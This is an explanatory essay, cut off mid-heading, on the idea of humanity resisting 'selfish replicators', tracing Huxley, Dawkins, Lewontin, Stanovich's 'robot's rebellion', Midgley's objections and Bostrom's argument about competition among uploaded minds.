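# The idea that humanity must steer its own future against mindless replicators, from evolutionary theory to AI risk

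## What a replicator is and how the call to resist began

Evolutionary biologists explain the traits of living things largely by the success of the genes behind them. A body dies after a few years or decades, but copies of its genes may persist in its descendants for millions of years. Genes have no aims, and they can spread whether or not they make life better for the bodies that carry them. Since the late nineteenth century, some scientists and philosophers have concluded that humans, who have aims and can foresee consequences, should resist this process or take charge of it. Later writers extended the argument to culture, then to competition among firms, states and minds run as software, and most recently to AI systems.

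### Replicators, vehicles and memes

Most of the vocabulary comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Dawkins asked what must be true of all life, wherever it exists, even if it were based on silicon or on electronic circuits with no chemistry. He bet on one principle, that all life evolves through the differential survival of replicating entities. A *replicator* is anything that leaves copies of itself and whose nature affects how many copies it leaves. The standard example on Earth is the gene, a stretch of DNA. Dawkins attributed the gene's long monopoly to this planet's history and saw no reason why it had to last.

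Predators and bad winters act on bodies, and the genes inside spread or disappear depending on how those bodies fare. Dawkins at first called such a body a "survival machine" and later a *vehicle*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) illustrates the difference with a chicken. DNA in the chicken's egg can be the ancestor of an endless line of copies, while DNA in its wing is not passed on to offspring. The chicken itself is not a replicator, because it does not copy itself as a whole. Some philosophers of biology would rather drop the idea of copying and speak of "reproducers", things that produce more things of their kind, which include chickens and humans.

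Dawkins then claimed that a new replicator had already appeared. Dissatisfied with colleagues who explained every human custom by some advantage to the genes, he proposed that culture has its own units, which spread from brain to brain by imitation. He called these units *memes*; his examples include tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. Cultural copying also occurs in birds. On an island off New Zealand, P. F. Jenkins found about nine distinct songs among the male saddlebacks. Young males learned songs from neighbours rather than inheriting them from their fathers. Occasionally a bird miscopied a song, creating a new one that other birds then learned.

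Memes compete too, mainly for the limited time and attention of human brains. A custom can therefore spread because it is good at spreading, whether or not it helps anyone's genes or life. Dawkins's example is priestly celibacy. A gene for celibacy would soon disappear. But if marriage takes up time a priest would otherwise spend influencing his flock, the habit of celibacy could pass from priests to boys more successfully than the habit of marriage, even though celibate priests don't pass on their genes.

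Dawkins repeatedly said that words like "selfish" are shorthand. Saying that genes "try" to increase their numbers means only that the genes we find around us are those whose effects increase their numbers.

Dawkins was less sure whether ideas are copied accurately enough to count as replicators. He admitted to being on "shaky ground", because people change what they hear before they pass it on. He argued that the meme of Darwin's theory, for example, is the core shared by everyone who understands it, and that differences in how they express it are not part of the meme. This definition saves the term but weakens it, because one can identify the core only after seeing what survived the retelling. The larger argument is stronger than the concept of the meme, because natural selection requires much less than exact copying.

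### Selection without foresight

How much less is clear from the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, whose statement of Darwin's argument is, as Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, remarks, perhaps the one that people cite most. It has three conditions:

1. *Variation.* Members of a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
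2. *Differential reproduction.* Members that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. *Heredity.* Parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to later generations.

A population evolves as long as the three conditions hold. Lewontin restated them in 1985, in a passage that *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes. In his version, heredity means only that offspring resemble their parents, and the three conditions together are necessary and sufficient.

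The list does not require genes, and Lewontin noted that cultural inheritance would do. It does not require scarcity either. Selection occurs even between two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use, if one divides faster. Nor do the things being selected have to be alive. Lewontin described experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a solution containing its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and some of the faulty strands copied faster than the original. When the solution contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original strand doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. So the mutant was "fitter" only when the chemical was present. *Fitness* here means the rate at which a type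 leaves copies or descendants in a given environment, and is not a judgment of its merit.

A line of algebra gives the speed. Let *p* be the share of the population that belongs to some type, *w* the average number of offspring that its members leave, and mean *w* the average for the whole population. The type's share in the next generation is

p′ = p · w / (mean w)

This follows from counting offspring. In a population of *N*, the type has *pN* members, who leave *pNw* offspring, and the whole population leaves *N* times mean *w*. The type's share of the next generation is the first number divided by the second, so *N* cancels.

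Suppose a type makes up 1% of a population and its members leave 1.1 offspring on average, while everyone else leaves 1. Mean fitness is 0.01 × 1.1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.001, so the type's share goes from 1% to about 1.1%, a change hardly anyone would notice. But the ratio of the type to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so the type passes half of the population once the ratio has grown more than 99-fold, which happens in generation 49. Reaching 99% takes about as many generations again. With an advantage of 1%, the type still takes over, but it needs about 462 generations to pass half.

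In the formula, each generation's shares depend only on the previous generation's shares and how many offspring each type left, not on what happens later. A type can therefore take over while the whole population heads for extinction. If the favoured type leaves 0.99 offspring per member and everyone else leaves 0.9, the ratio between them is still 1.1. The favoured type still passes half of the population in generation 49, but by then the population has shrunk to about 1.2% of its original size.

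The arithmetic holds only if the advantage stays constant, and often it does not. Lewontin thought that selection might usually depend on the make-up of the population. When the advantage is constant, change can be very fast. In the evening primrose, pollen with one version of a gene outcompetes pollen with the other by 2.7 to 1. At that rate, with nothing working against it, the losing version becomes ten times rarer in 2.3 generations.

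Usually something does work against it. Lewontin collected cases in which the variant that outcompetes the others inside an organism ruins the organism. In a mutant strain of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle displaces the normal one within the cell, but a fungus with only the abnormal kind dies. Similarly, in cancer, a line of cells escapes the body's controls and crowds out the rest. The mould survives as a species because there are many individual fungi, and those killed by the particle leave no descendants. A single worldwide civilisation may well lack such a safeguard.

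### What "humans as replicators" can mean

Writers on this subject often call human beings replicators, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

The phrase is wrong in the strict biological sense. A person is a vehicle for genes and memes, just as a chicken is a vehicle for its genes. Parents do not copy themselves. A child receives half of each parent's genes, a grandchild receives about a quarter of each grandparent's, and the share keeps shrinking with each generation. Dawkins observed that Elizabeth II, though a direct descendant of William the Conqueror, quite probably carried none of his genes. Resisting the replicators in this sense means acting against the tendencies that our own genes and memes have built into us.

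The phrase can also refer to human lineages, meaning families, peoples or religious communities that multiply at different rates. People are not copied, but Lewontin's conditions can still hold, because people differ, have different numbers of children, and raise children who resemble them through inheritance and upbringing. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy (1988), in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, used the word this way when she wrote of generations of people spent as "selfish and kin-selected replicators". The formula then applies to shares of the human population, and the worry is that people who put other things before reproduction will become a smaller share.

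Digital minds are minds that run as software. One kind would be an upload, a copy of a human brain, though no one has made one. An upload would literally be a replicator, because each duplicate would carry over the whole mind, including its memories, skills and values, without losing half at each step. Generations could also be short. Software duplicated once a day would go through 49 generations in seven weeks, which would take humans 1,225 years at 25 years per generation.

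An argument that holds for one of these may fail for another. For example, a woman who decides to have no children successfully defies her genes, but she does nothing to stop other lineages from outgrowing hers. If she thinks this is a problem, her decision makes it very slightly worse.

### From the cosmic process to the selfish replicators

The call to resist is older than the concept of a replicator. In May 1893 the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave a lecture in Oxford called "Evolution and Ethics". He argued against people who held that because the struggle for existence had perfected plants and animals, society should trust it to perfect human beings.

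Huxley had two arguments against them. He granted that moral feelings had probably evolved, but said that immoral feelings had evolved too, and that the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". That a feeling evolved is therefore no reason to prefer it. His other argument was that people hear "fittest" as "best", although the fittest are only those best suited to the conditions, which doesn't make them morally better. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. If it grew hotter, the valley of the Thames might suit only the inhabitants of a tropical jungle.

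From this Huxley concluded that society progresses by checking the "cosmic process" at every step and replacing it with an ethical process, which aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". The cosmic process was his name for the whole course of natural change, which among living things takes the form of a struggle for existence. He thought moral progress depended on combating this process, not on imitating it or running away from it. In his view, the Indian ascetics and the Stoics had seen the evil clearly but had run away from it through renunciation. He thought the combat had begun long ago, in law, custom, farming and science. Civilised societies now punished as crimes the cunning and ferocity that had once helped human beings succeed.

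He did not promise victory, because he expected human nature, formed by millions of years of severe training, to remain a "tenacious and powerful enemy" for as long as the world lasted. He also thought that life on Earth would eventually decline whatever anyone did. But he saw no limit to what intelligence and will could do before then, over a period longer than recorded history, if people organised them in common effort. He thought people might even change human nature, as breeders had turned a relative of the wolf into a sheepdog. His grandson Julian Huxley later followed this line of thought into eugenics.

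The lecture surprised its public. The philosopher Andrew Seth wrote later in 1893, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, that coming from the "prophet of evolution" it had the air of a recantation. The critic Leslie Stephen had already objected that August, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, that humanity may well lose a fight against the cosmos. Huxley's text contains an answer of sorts. He argued that the energy at work in human beings can influence nature's course because it is akin to the energy at work in the rest of nature. People had already drained land, bred cattle and restrained one another by law. These examples show that some resistance works for some time, which is roughly what he claimed.

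Huxley called on people to resist the struggle among organisms, which survived in each person as the old instincts of "the ape and tiger". Eighty-three years later, Dawkins called on them to resist the replicators instead. His chapter on memes ends with what he called a note of qualified hope, which rests on human foresight. A gene or a meme cannot give up a short-term advantage for a larger gain later, because it cannot anticipate the gain. Dawkins uses a "conspiracy of doves" to illustrate this kind of trade-off.

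The illustration comes from the theory of animal conflict. In an example with invented numbers, two animals contest a prize worth 4. A "hawk" fights until it wins or is injured, and an injured animal loses 6. A "dove" makes threats but gives way to a fighter. Two doves share the prize, averaging 2 each. A hawk that meets a dove takes all 4. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning 4 or losing 6, so they average −1. In a population of doves everyone averages 2, but a lone hawk gets 4, so hawks spread until they make up two thirds of the population. At that point hawks and doves do equally well, and biologists call the mix evolutionarily stable. Selection moves the population there even though each animal then averages only two thirds of a point, a third of what it would get if all were doves.

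Dawkins argued that people can see what they would all gain by behaving as doves, and can discuss how to make the arrangement work. He hoped that humans were capable of genuine altruism but declined to argue for it. Even if everyone is fundamentally selfish, he argued, foresight lets people put their long-term interests ahead of their short-term ones. He then wrote the sentence that later writers have quoted ever since: "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators."

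In context this is a claim about what people can do, and Dawkins did not predict that they would do it. He assumed less goodwill than Huxley, who had demanded self-restraint and help for one's neighbours. Assuming less makes the claim easier to defend but leaves it incomplete. In the example above, an animal with perfect foresight would see the benefit of the conspiracy, but it would also see that a lone hawk gets 4, so foresight alone does not hold the agreement together. Huxley addressed enforcement by describing even the most rudimentary society as a pack whose members agree to use their combined force against anyone who breaks the common rules. Dawkins does not explain in his chapter how the doves would enforce their agreement.

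It also leaves open who is rebelling. If minds consist largely of memes, a decision to defy one's genes may just be the effect of a successful meme. A celibate priest defies his genes, but on Dawkins's account he does so as a survival machine for a religion. Dawkins wrote that people can also defy the memes of their indoctrination, but he did not say what they would use to do so. The psychologist Keith Stanovich later built a research programme around that question.

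By 1988 biologists were discussing the two appeals together. In *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, the evolutionary theorist George C. Williams argued that modern biology supported Huxley and justified an even harsher judgement of nature. Philosophers call inferring that something ought to be so because it is so the naturalistic fallacy. Williams proposed the reverse inference, that what is so in the biological world normally ought not to be. In her reply, Hrdy admired the rebels but thought their task "very nearly insurmountable". She doubted that anyone could devise a widely acceptable morality free of the legacy of generations of selection.

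Huxley's argument answers part of her doubt. If a value's evolutionary origin cannot justify it, that origin cannot discredit it either, so a morality shaped by evolution may still be a good one. Her practical doubt remains, because people with that evolutionary legacy would have to agree on a common morality and then keep to it even when they would gain by breaking it.

A more general claim by Dawkins carried the argument beyond biology. He argued that whenever conditions allow a new kind of replicator to copy itself, it will tend to take over and start an evolution that need not serve the old one. He had culture in mind, but the novelist Samuel Butler had already suspected in the 1860s that machines might be next to take over.

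Five views have grown out of this. Some writers think reflective individuals can override their genes and memes. Others think only coordinated control can protect what people value. A third group would let selection continue, or would accept that other kinds of beings inherit the future. The last two views concern AI directly. One is that AI systems are becoming replicators that compete with people, and the other is that people breed these systems, which need not turn selfish. The five camps disagree on four questions. The first is whether humans will remain able to defy the replicators, and the main evidence on this is birth rates. The second is whether AI systems already evolve outside human control. The third is whether rivals can restrain their competition, and what that restraint would risk. The fourth is who would do the steering, and by which values.

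## The view that reflective people can override their genes and memes

On one reading, a person can act on Dawkins's call to rebel alone, without agreement among rivals. Unlike a gene, a person can foresee where an urge leads, dislike the result and do something else. Contraception is the standard example, since it lets people enjoy sex without having the children who would spread the genes for enjoying it.

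Dawkins left open how a mind could do this. Keith Stanovich, who studied reasoning at the University of Toronto, gave the fullest account in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). The title comes from Dawkins's description of bodies as "lumbering robots" that genes build and inhabit. The rebellion is a programme of self-reform through which people would set their own goals instead of passively serving the replicators. The philosopher David Hull preferred the neutral word "interactor" to "vehicle", and Stanovich agreed that it was more accurate, but he kept "vehicle" because he wanted readers to be disturbed enough to act.

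### The long leash

Genes affect behaviour by shaping how the body and brain develop, and they cannot control it from one minute to the next. The biologist E. O. Wilson had claimed that genes always keep culture on a leash. According to the psychologist Susan Blackmore's review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, Stanovich argues that the leash can be short or long. A bacterium is on a short leash, and its genes may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances. A long-lived animal with a complicated life meets situations that no fixed list of responses covers, so its genes can only give it general goals and some ability to work out how to reach them.

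Stanovich compares a car with a Mars explorer to explain how genes control behavior. A driver controls every turn of a car, but signals took too long to reach Mars for NASA's engineers to steer a vehicle that way, so they gave it general goals and a flexible intelligence. In unforeseen conditions, pursuing those goals may no longer produce what the engineers wanted. In Stanovich's account, genes control humans less directly than any other organism, and only humans have discovered that their interests differ from those of their genes.

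The interests of genes and their carriers differ because a gene spreads if on average it leaves more copies of itself, even when it makes its carriers' lives shorter or more miserable. In the Point of Inquiry podcast interview *Keith Stanovich* (2007), Stanovich said that natural selection optimises for genes, while logic, science and decision theory are ways of optimising for human beings. He therefore counts simply being rational, in the sense of choosing good means to one's own goals, as the first stage of the rebellion.

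### Overriding an urge

Stanovich divides thinking into two kinds. The first consists of many fast processes that start automatically, which he calls TASS, for "the autonomous set of systems". They include responses to hunger, thirst and sexual stimulation, built-in preferences and some quick ways of reasoning. The second is slow analytic thought, which lets people consider situations that have not happened.

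In rough outline, an override begins when the fast systems produce an urge, say for a second slice of cake. The person uses analytic thought to work out what will follow from eating it, and compares that with what she wants on reflection, such as staying healthy. If the two conflict, she suppresses the urge and does something else. People often fail at this last step, and they plan for that too. Stanovich's example is the dieter who empties the refrigerator today because she knows she will overeat in twelve hours if it is full.

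Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, summarize the theory that Stanovich developed with Richard West. The theory distinguishes evolutionary rationality, which concerns what spreads genes, from normative rationality, which concerns reasoning well in pursuit of one's own ends. In this theory, slow thought mainly serves normative rationality.

Most of the cases Stanovich features in the book are laboratory reasoning problems. In the four-card task, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and most overlook the card showing an odd number. In framing problems, people change their choice when the same outcome is described as deaths instead of lives saved. In the Linda task, people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and many judge that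 she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People who answer quickly judge by resemblance, and they need slower thought to notice the mistake.

Another problem, which West and Stanovich studied separately in *Is probability matching smart?* (2003), shows what such a mistake costs. A light flashes red 70% of the time and green 30%, in random order, and a person earns money for each correct guess. Many people guess red about 70% of the time, a habit that psychologists call *probability matching*. Their guesses are right when they say red and the light is red, or when they say green and the light is green:

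0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Someone who always guesses red is right 70% of the time. Guessing green some of the time lowers that rate, because each green guess has only a 30% chance of being right. If *p* is the probability of the more likely colour, matching lowers the success rate by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is 12 percentage points here and never more than 12.5.

A tendency to match could still have been useful to our ancestors. In an invented example, one field supplies 70 meals a day and another supplies 30, and ten animals each choose a field and share its food equally. If all ten go to the richer field, each gets 7 meals, and any one of them could get 30 by leaving. Once seven are in the richer field and three in the poorer, each gets 10 meals and none would gain by moving. An animal that divided its days 70/30 between the fields would do well in these conditions. In the laboratory,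 people don't share the reward, so matching only loses them money.

It is less certain that slow thought stops people from matching. On the override theory, matching is a hasty answer that nobody checks. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* describes how it might arise: people judge, with almost no effort, that seven in ten will be red, and they guess in the same proportion. People with higher cognitive ability are more likely to choose red every time, which fits this theory. But Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008), in *The smart potential behind probability matching*, describe a rival explanation, that people match because they search for patterns even in random sequences. In earlier experiments, people who had to do a verbal memory task at the same time chose the likelier event more often. The override theory predicts the opposite, since distraction should weaken slow thought and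 leave more mistakes uncorrected. People who take longer over matching problems also tend to do worse at them. Probably some people match because they don't think about the problem and others because they search hard for patterns that aren't there, and only the first group needs what Stanovich recommends.

Evolutionary psychologists have a more basic objection. Cosmides and Tooby (2021), in *Adaptationism*, accept that the methods of mathematicians, economists and philosophers help with evolutionarily new problems, such as producing scientific knowledge, but deny that anything justifies judging human rationality by those methods. Stanovich had already accused their field of assuming that genes keep people on a short leash. He seems right that showing that a habit once served the genes explains why people have it but does not show that it serves those people now. A person who wants the money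 but gets 58% of it when she could have had 70% has done badly by her own standard, even if the habit behind her choices once served her genes.

His examples are weaker as evidence of rebellion, because many involve no conflict between a person's interests and the spread of her genes. Someone who resists sugar may live longer and raise more children, which also spreads her genes. She has overridden only a preference that suited a time when sugar was scarce. Supporting Dawkins's claim requires cases in which a person benefits but passes on fewer of her genes, as with contraception. The laboratory problems show at most that people can suppress a quick response. Contraception makes it easy to accept the inference that the same ability extends to desires on which reproduction depends. But it shows only that individuals can rebel, and later writers object that those who do will be outcompeted.

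### Judging memes by other memes

Overriding an inherited urge is not enough to make a person free, because the goal she prefers may have come from her culture. Stanovich therefore adds a second stage to the rebellion. Psychologists usually ask what about certain people leads them to hold certain beliefs. Stanovich told Point of Inquiry that the meme concept prompts the opposite question, what about certain beliefs leads many people to hold them. Beliefs may spread for reasons other than truth or usefulness. A suicide bomber dies acting on his beliefs, but those beliefs spread if the attack inspires imitators. Stanovich granted that the vast majority of beliefs probably spread because they help the people who hold them.

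Stanovich cares most about the distinction between memes people have examined and memes they have merely absorbed, such as the religion of their childhood or the fashions of their teens. His chapter on memes gives four tests for deciding which to keep. He says people should avoid memes that physically harm them, accept beliefs only if they are true, avoid goals that would rule out adopting other goals later, and avoid any meme that resists evaluation. A creed that treats doubt as a sin fails the last test, which is serious because it stops believers from applying the other three.

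The tests do not always favour reasoning over gut feeling. Blackmore recounts Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck acts out of friendship and sympathy, but the morality he was taught makes him feel guilty. If he overrode his feelings with his principles, he would turn Jim in. Stanovich argues that Huck never examined those principles. With better critical tools, he could have rejected them and would not have had to choose between his conscience and his friend.

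Those critical tools, including science, logic and the four tests, are also memes we got from other people, so a sceptic can ask why we should trust them to judge other memes. Stanovich admits that we have no neutral standpoint. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must replace their boat's rotten planks at sea. They can stand on some planks while they replace others, then stand on the new planks to replace the ones they stood on first. Similarly, a person can use her respect for evidence to question a political belief, and later ask whether her standards of evidence are any good.

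The method is not guaranteed to work. As Stanovich says in the interview, the sailors may begin by standing on a rotten plank and lose everything. He is confident in it because science also uses some tools to check others, and has made a lot of progress without a foundation. The comparison is more encouraging for factual beliefs, which a failed prediction can show to be wrong, than for goals. Two people who start with different values could each make their own values consistent and still disagree with each other.

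For goals, Stanovich relies on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between wanting something and wanting to want it. Two addicts may behave identically, but one simply takes the drug while the other takes it and wishes he did not want it. Frankfurt called the first a "wanton", and Stanovich thinks the second is a different type of being, even though he fails to resist the drug. A person whose desires match those she wants to have has what the philosopher Robert Nozick called rational integration. Stanovich thinks this is roughly what a meaningful life amounts to if Darwin was right.

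### Midgley's objection that genes have no motives

The idea of rebelling against the tyranny of genes makes sense only if genes can be tyrants. In *Gene-juggling* (1979), an attack on Dawkins, the philosopher Mary Midgley began by saying that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Self-interest requires a self, she argued, and "there are no selves in the DNA". She accepted that "selfish" was a metaphor, but objected that Dawkins still relied on the part of it he had disowned, because he could get from selfish genes to selfish people only by giving genes motives. To show what can be inferred from survival, she imagined travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert, some of whom may unknowingly have used up water that would have saved others. We can conclude from their survival that they were strong, but nothing about their characters.

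Dawkins (1981) replied in *In Defence of Selfish Genes* that she had ignored his definition of selfishness. Biologists call a thing selfish, whatever its motives, if its behaviour raises its own chances of survival at another's expense, and altruistic if the effect is the reverse. An oak that grew fewer leaves than would be best for it, and so let light through to the saplings nearby, would count as altruistic. He added that nobody objects when physicists say that particles have "charm". He insisted that, on this definition, the statement that people are machines for preserving selfish genes was literally true, not a metaphor.

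Dawkins also denied that selfish genes imply selfish people. A gene that makes mothers care for their young tends to outlast a gene for neglect, because the young who receive care are more likely to survive and carry copies of it. So genes that are selfish by his definition can produce devoted mothers. He said he doubted that human emotional nature was fundamentally selfish.

Dawkins was right about the definition. A later defence, *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins*, agrees, and notes that even a writer usually sympathetic to Midgley thought she had badly misunderstood the theory. But Midgley had also quoted a line from the opening of *The Selfish Gene* that urges readers to teach generosity "because we are born selfish", and the definition does not support that line. The selfishness of genes does not show that we are born selfish in the ordinary sense, and being born selfish in the technical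 sense tells us nothing about how children feel. In *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, Midgley (1983) apologised for losing her temper but said that her basic objections remained.

Midgley and Dawkins also disagreed about genetics. Midgley argued that genes interact in such complicated ways that no single gene could control a piece of behaviour, as Dawkins's models seemed to require. Dawkins compared the genes to a recipe, in which changing one word can change the whole cake even though no word corresponds to a particular crumb. Similarly, a gene "for" a behaviour is one that makes a difference to it. The argument about rebellion depends little on this dispute, and Stanovich says that no dispute over the details of evolution affects his case.

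The idea of rebellion survives Midgley's criticism if it doesn't assume a tyrant to rebel against. A person rebels when she acts for her own reasons in a way that leaves fewer copies of her genes than her evolved tendencies would have. But Midgley's criticism does change the account of what enables people to rebel. Dawkins had written that pure, disinterested altruism has no place in nature and that people would have to cultivate it from nothing. Midgley asked how anyone could even conceive of a generous society without kindly feelings to begin with. Animals care for their young without hope of repayment, and she cites Jane Goodall's observation that a chimpanzee who has attacked a subordinate will usually soon calm it with a touch or an embrace. If people have inherited such feelings too, the rebel uses one part of her evolved nature against another, much as Huck did.

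### Who does the rebelling

If genes and memes have formed us completely, Midgley also asked, who are the "we" that turn against them? Dawkins did not take up this question in his reply. Blackmore, who ended her book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel", shares most of Stanovich's premises but thinks they leave him with no answer. He agrees with her that the brain contains no inner self that is aware of everything and makes the decisions. Most people who call for human autonomy have that inner self in mind. Without it, she argues, there are only replicators and vehicles, and she sees no reason to side with the vehicles. One might rationally decide that human bodies are a scourge and put the planet's ecosystem first. One might prefer the survival of human genes to that of any individual, or value great science and literature above both.

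In a review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, the philosopher Tom Clark also suggests that the wish to be autonomous may itself come from the replicators. Our ancestors may have included many independent types who became leaders and got more than their followers, and Western culture praises doing things one's own way in songs and slogans. Rebelling against genes and memes could then be one more thing they have made people do. According to Clark, Stanovich's answer is that the questioning matters in itself, even though nobody chose to be the kind of creature that questions.

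Some readers have proposed experience as a third source of values, besides genes and memes. In *Stanovich, 'The Robot's Rebellion' (mini-review)*, an online discussion of the book, one commenter estimates that when someone learns a new knot, perhaps 10% of the skill comes from other people and 90% from fumbling with the rope. Another argues that people learn values as well as skills from experience, and so acquire a standpoint that is neither gene nor meme. An opponent replies that genes built the brain that does the learning, and that other people constantly try to influence what it learns to value. Both can be true, because a value can be a person's own even if it has causes outside her. Otherwise, no value could belong to anyone.

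Blackmore's objection combines two problems, and Stanovich can solve the first more easily than the second. The first is whether overriding an impulse requires an inner self. It requires only a brain in which one process can detect a conflict and stop another, and even people who diet with little success have such brains. The second is why the override should serve the vehicle, which no account of the mechanism can settle. Midgley's argument against Dawkins helps Stanovich here. If genes have no feelings or motives, then nothing is bad for a gene, including extinction, and the same is true of a tune or a theory. Human beings can be happy or miserable, which is a good reason to put them before replicators. But it gives nobody a reason to put herself before other people, and it also applies to any animal that can suffer. It therefore supports concern for everyone's welfare, which is more than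 the personal autonomy that Stanovich set out to defend.

### Whether memes are replicators

Genes are fairly distinct stretches of DNA that cells copy with great accuracy. Culture has no units this distinct, and Dawkins himself had doubts about how accurately people copy ideas. Midgley thought the concept of memes was hopeless. She argued that units of inheritance need to be permanent, distinct and separable, and that pieces of culture obviously are not. She also thought the concept led people to ask silly questions. Someone who wants to understand dances should ask which human tastes and needs they satisfy, not what dances gain by using people. She thought the mistake was worse with scientific theories, because what matters about a theory is whether it is true. Nor did she think bad ideas needed a special explanation, since she put them down to ordinary failings such as vanity and laziness.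 *A Toolkit for Travelling Facts* records another common criticism, that the word "meme" is too vague to be useful because it covers skills, slogans and religions, but adds that some people evidently find it useful.

Stanovich declined to argue over whether memes are real units or a metaphor. When asked in the interview, he said that his argument requires only that a belief can spread without being true or helping the person who holds it. This claim is much weaker than Dawkins's, and hard to deny. A chain letter that threatens bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain gets copied because of the threat. Midgley could rightly point to the credulity of the people who copy it, but explaining why they pass on this letter and throw others away requires looking at the letter's contents.

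If Midgley is right about units, Stanovich loses the parallel between two kinds of replicator, and the second stage of his rebellion becomes what teachers have long called critical thinking. The four tests work just as well on beliefs that are not replicators. Midgley also asked why Dawkins's followers should succeed in thinking independently when, by Dawkins's own account, everyone who tried before them had only picked up more memes. Stanovich answers that people have only recently acquired the necessary tools, including decision theory and the knowledge that they are vehicles. Those tools have certainly improved science, but he offers much less evidence that they have changed what people want.

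## The view that only coordinated control can protect what we value

Suppose that Stanovich's programme succeeded, and millions of people learned to put their considered goals ahead of their genes. They would still share the world with people, firms and states that had learned nothing of the kind. If those others multiplied faster, reflective people would make up a smaller part of the world each generation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, developed this worry into an argument that people may be able to protect what they value only by controlling competition everywhere at once. It has seven steps:

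1. Among advanced minds, competition may favour types that lack what we value, such as consciousness or enjoyment.
2. If it does, those types will displace the rest, even if they start as a small minority.
3. Nobody can reliably stop such types from arising.
4. The remedy is therefore to change which types succeed.
5. Markets will not make that change unaided.
6. A country or other local power that makes it alone will lose ground to its rivals.
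7. Only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, can therefore make it last.

Bostrom presented the first step only as a possibility. He saw no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition leads to that outcome by default, and he wrote mainly to unsettle readers who trust evolution to keep producing improvements. The other steps concern what would follow if the possibility were real.

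### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, or software copies of human brains. An upload could duplicate itself almost instantly, so a population of uploads might double within days, faster than any economy grows. Even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light in every direction would add resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, while unrestricted copying would make the population grow exponentially. Income per mind would fall until minds could rarely afford to copy themselves, and a mind that spent anything on pleasure would have less left for copies. People today avoid this because they reproduce slowly and most of them don't want as many children as possible.

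In the scenario of the *mindless outsourcers*, engineers learn to separate uploaded minds into parts, or modules, and to connect them with parts of other minds. An upload can first hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to read its goals and run its life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. Uploads that keep doing everything themselves fall behind. Eventually the economy may contain only modules and clusters of modules, none of them conscious.

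Bostrom compares these clusters to corporations. A company can be more complex than any of its employees, but most people assume that it feels nothing beyond what the employees feel. A society of such clusters, with no conscious employees inside them, could be very rich but have no one to enjoy the riches. Bostrom objects to this outcome because the machines would not be conscious. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans in itself, since he thinks a conscious mind matters just as much on silicon.

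In the other scenario, *all work and no fun*, minds stay conscious but give up friendship, art, games and whatever else they once enjoyed for its own sake. Minds might leave the most copies of themselves by doing endless dull work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Neither future involves a sudden disaster. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already called such outcomes "whimpers", as opposed to the "bangs" of sudden extinction. He counted them as existential risks because a civilisation can permanently lose nearly everything of value while becoming more advanced.

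### Whether the things we value cost efficiency

Both scenarios assume that minds without consciousness or leisure would do more with the same resources. Bostrom gives some reasons to doubt this. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module tailored to fit it, in which case the most efficient bundle of abilities might be about the size of a human mind. Companies similarly buy some services and keep others in-house, because dealing with outsiders has its own costs. But human-type minds may be efficient only when they run on brains, which can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

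Competition might also preserve leisure activities if they serve as signals. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, because only a fit bird can support one. Jokes, poems and parties may work the same way among people. Bostrom is sceptical, because many displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Future agents might also hire auditors to check one another's qualities directly, much as lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches. Some costly displays also aren't worth having. For example, rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth at potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest.

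Some early readers argued about whether engineering conscious experience out of a mind would give it an advantage. Jeff Medina saw none, and pointed out that blind people don't outcompete the sighted. Wilson (2004) disagreed in a mailing-list reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*. He thought that human experience depends on our poor insight into our own workings, so a designer who insisted on keeping it would get a substantially less efficient mind. His reasons show that human brains reason wastefully, but not that every conscious mind must, and he himself saw enormous room for improving minds without removing subjectivity.

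Nobody knows whether consciousness or enjoyment puts a mind at a competitive disadvantage. Bostrom's argument works only if other kinds of mind do better in nearly every role, because conscious minds could survive in any role where they were best. The argument could still hold if consciousness and enjoyment were useful.

### How a small advantage takes over

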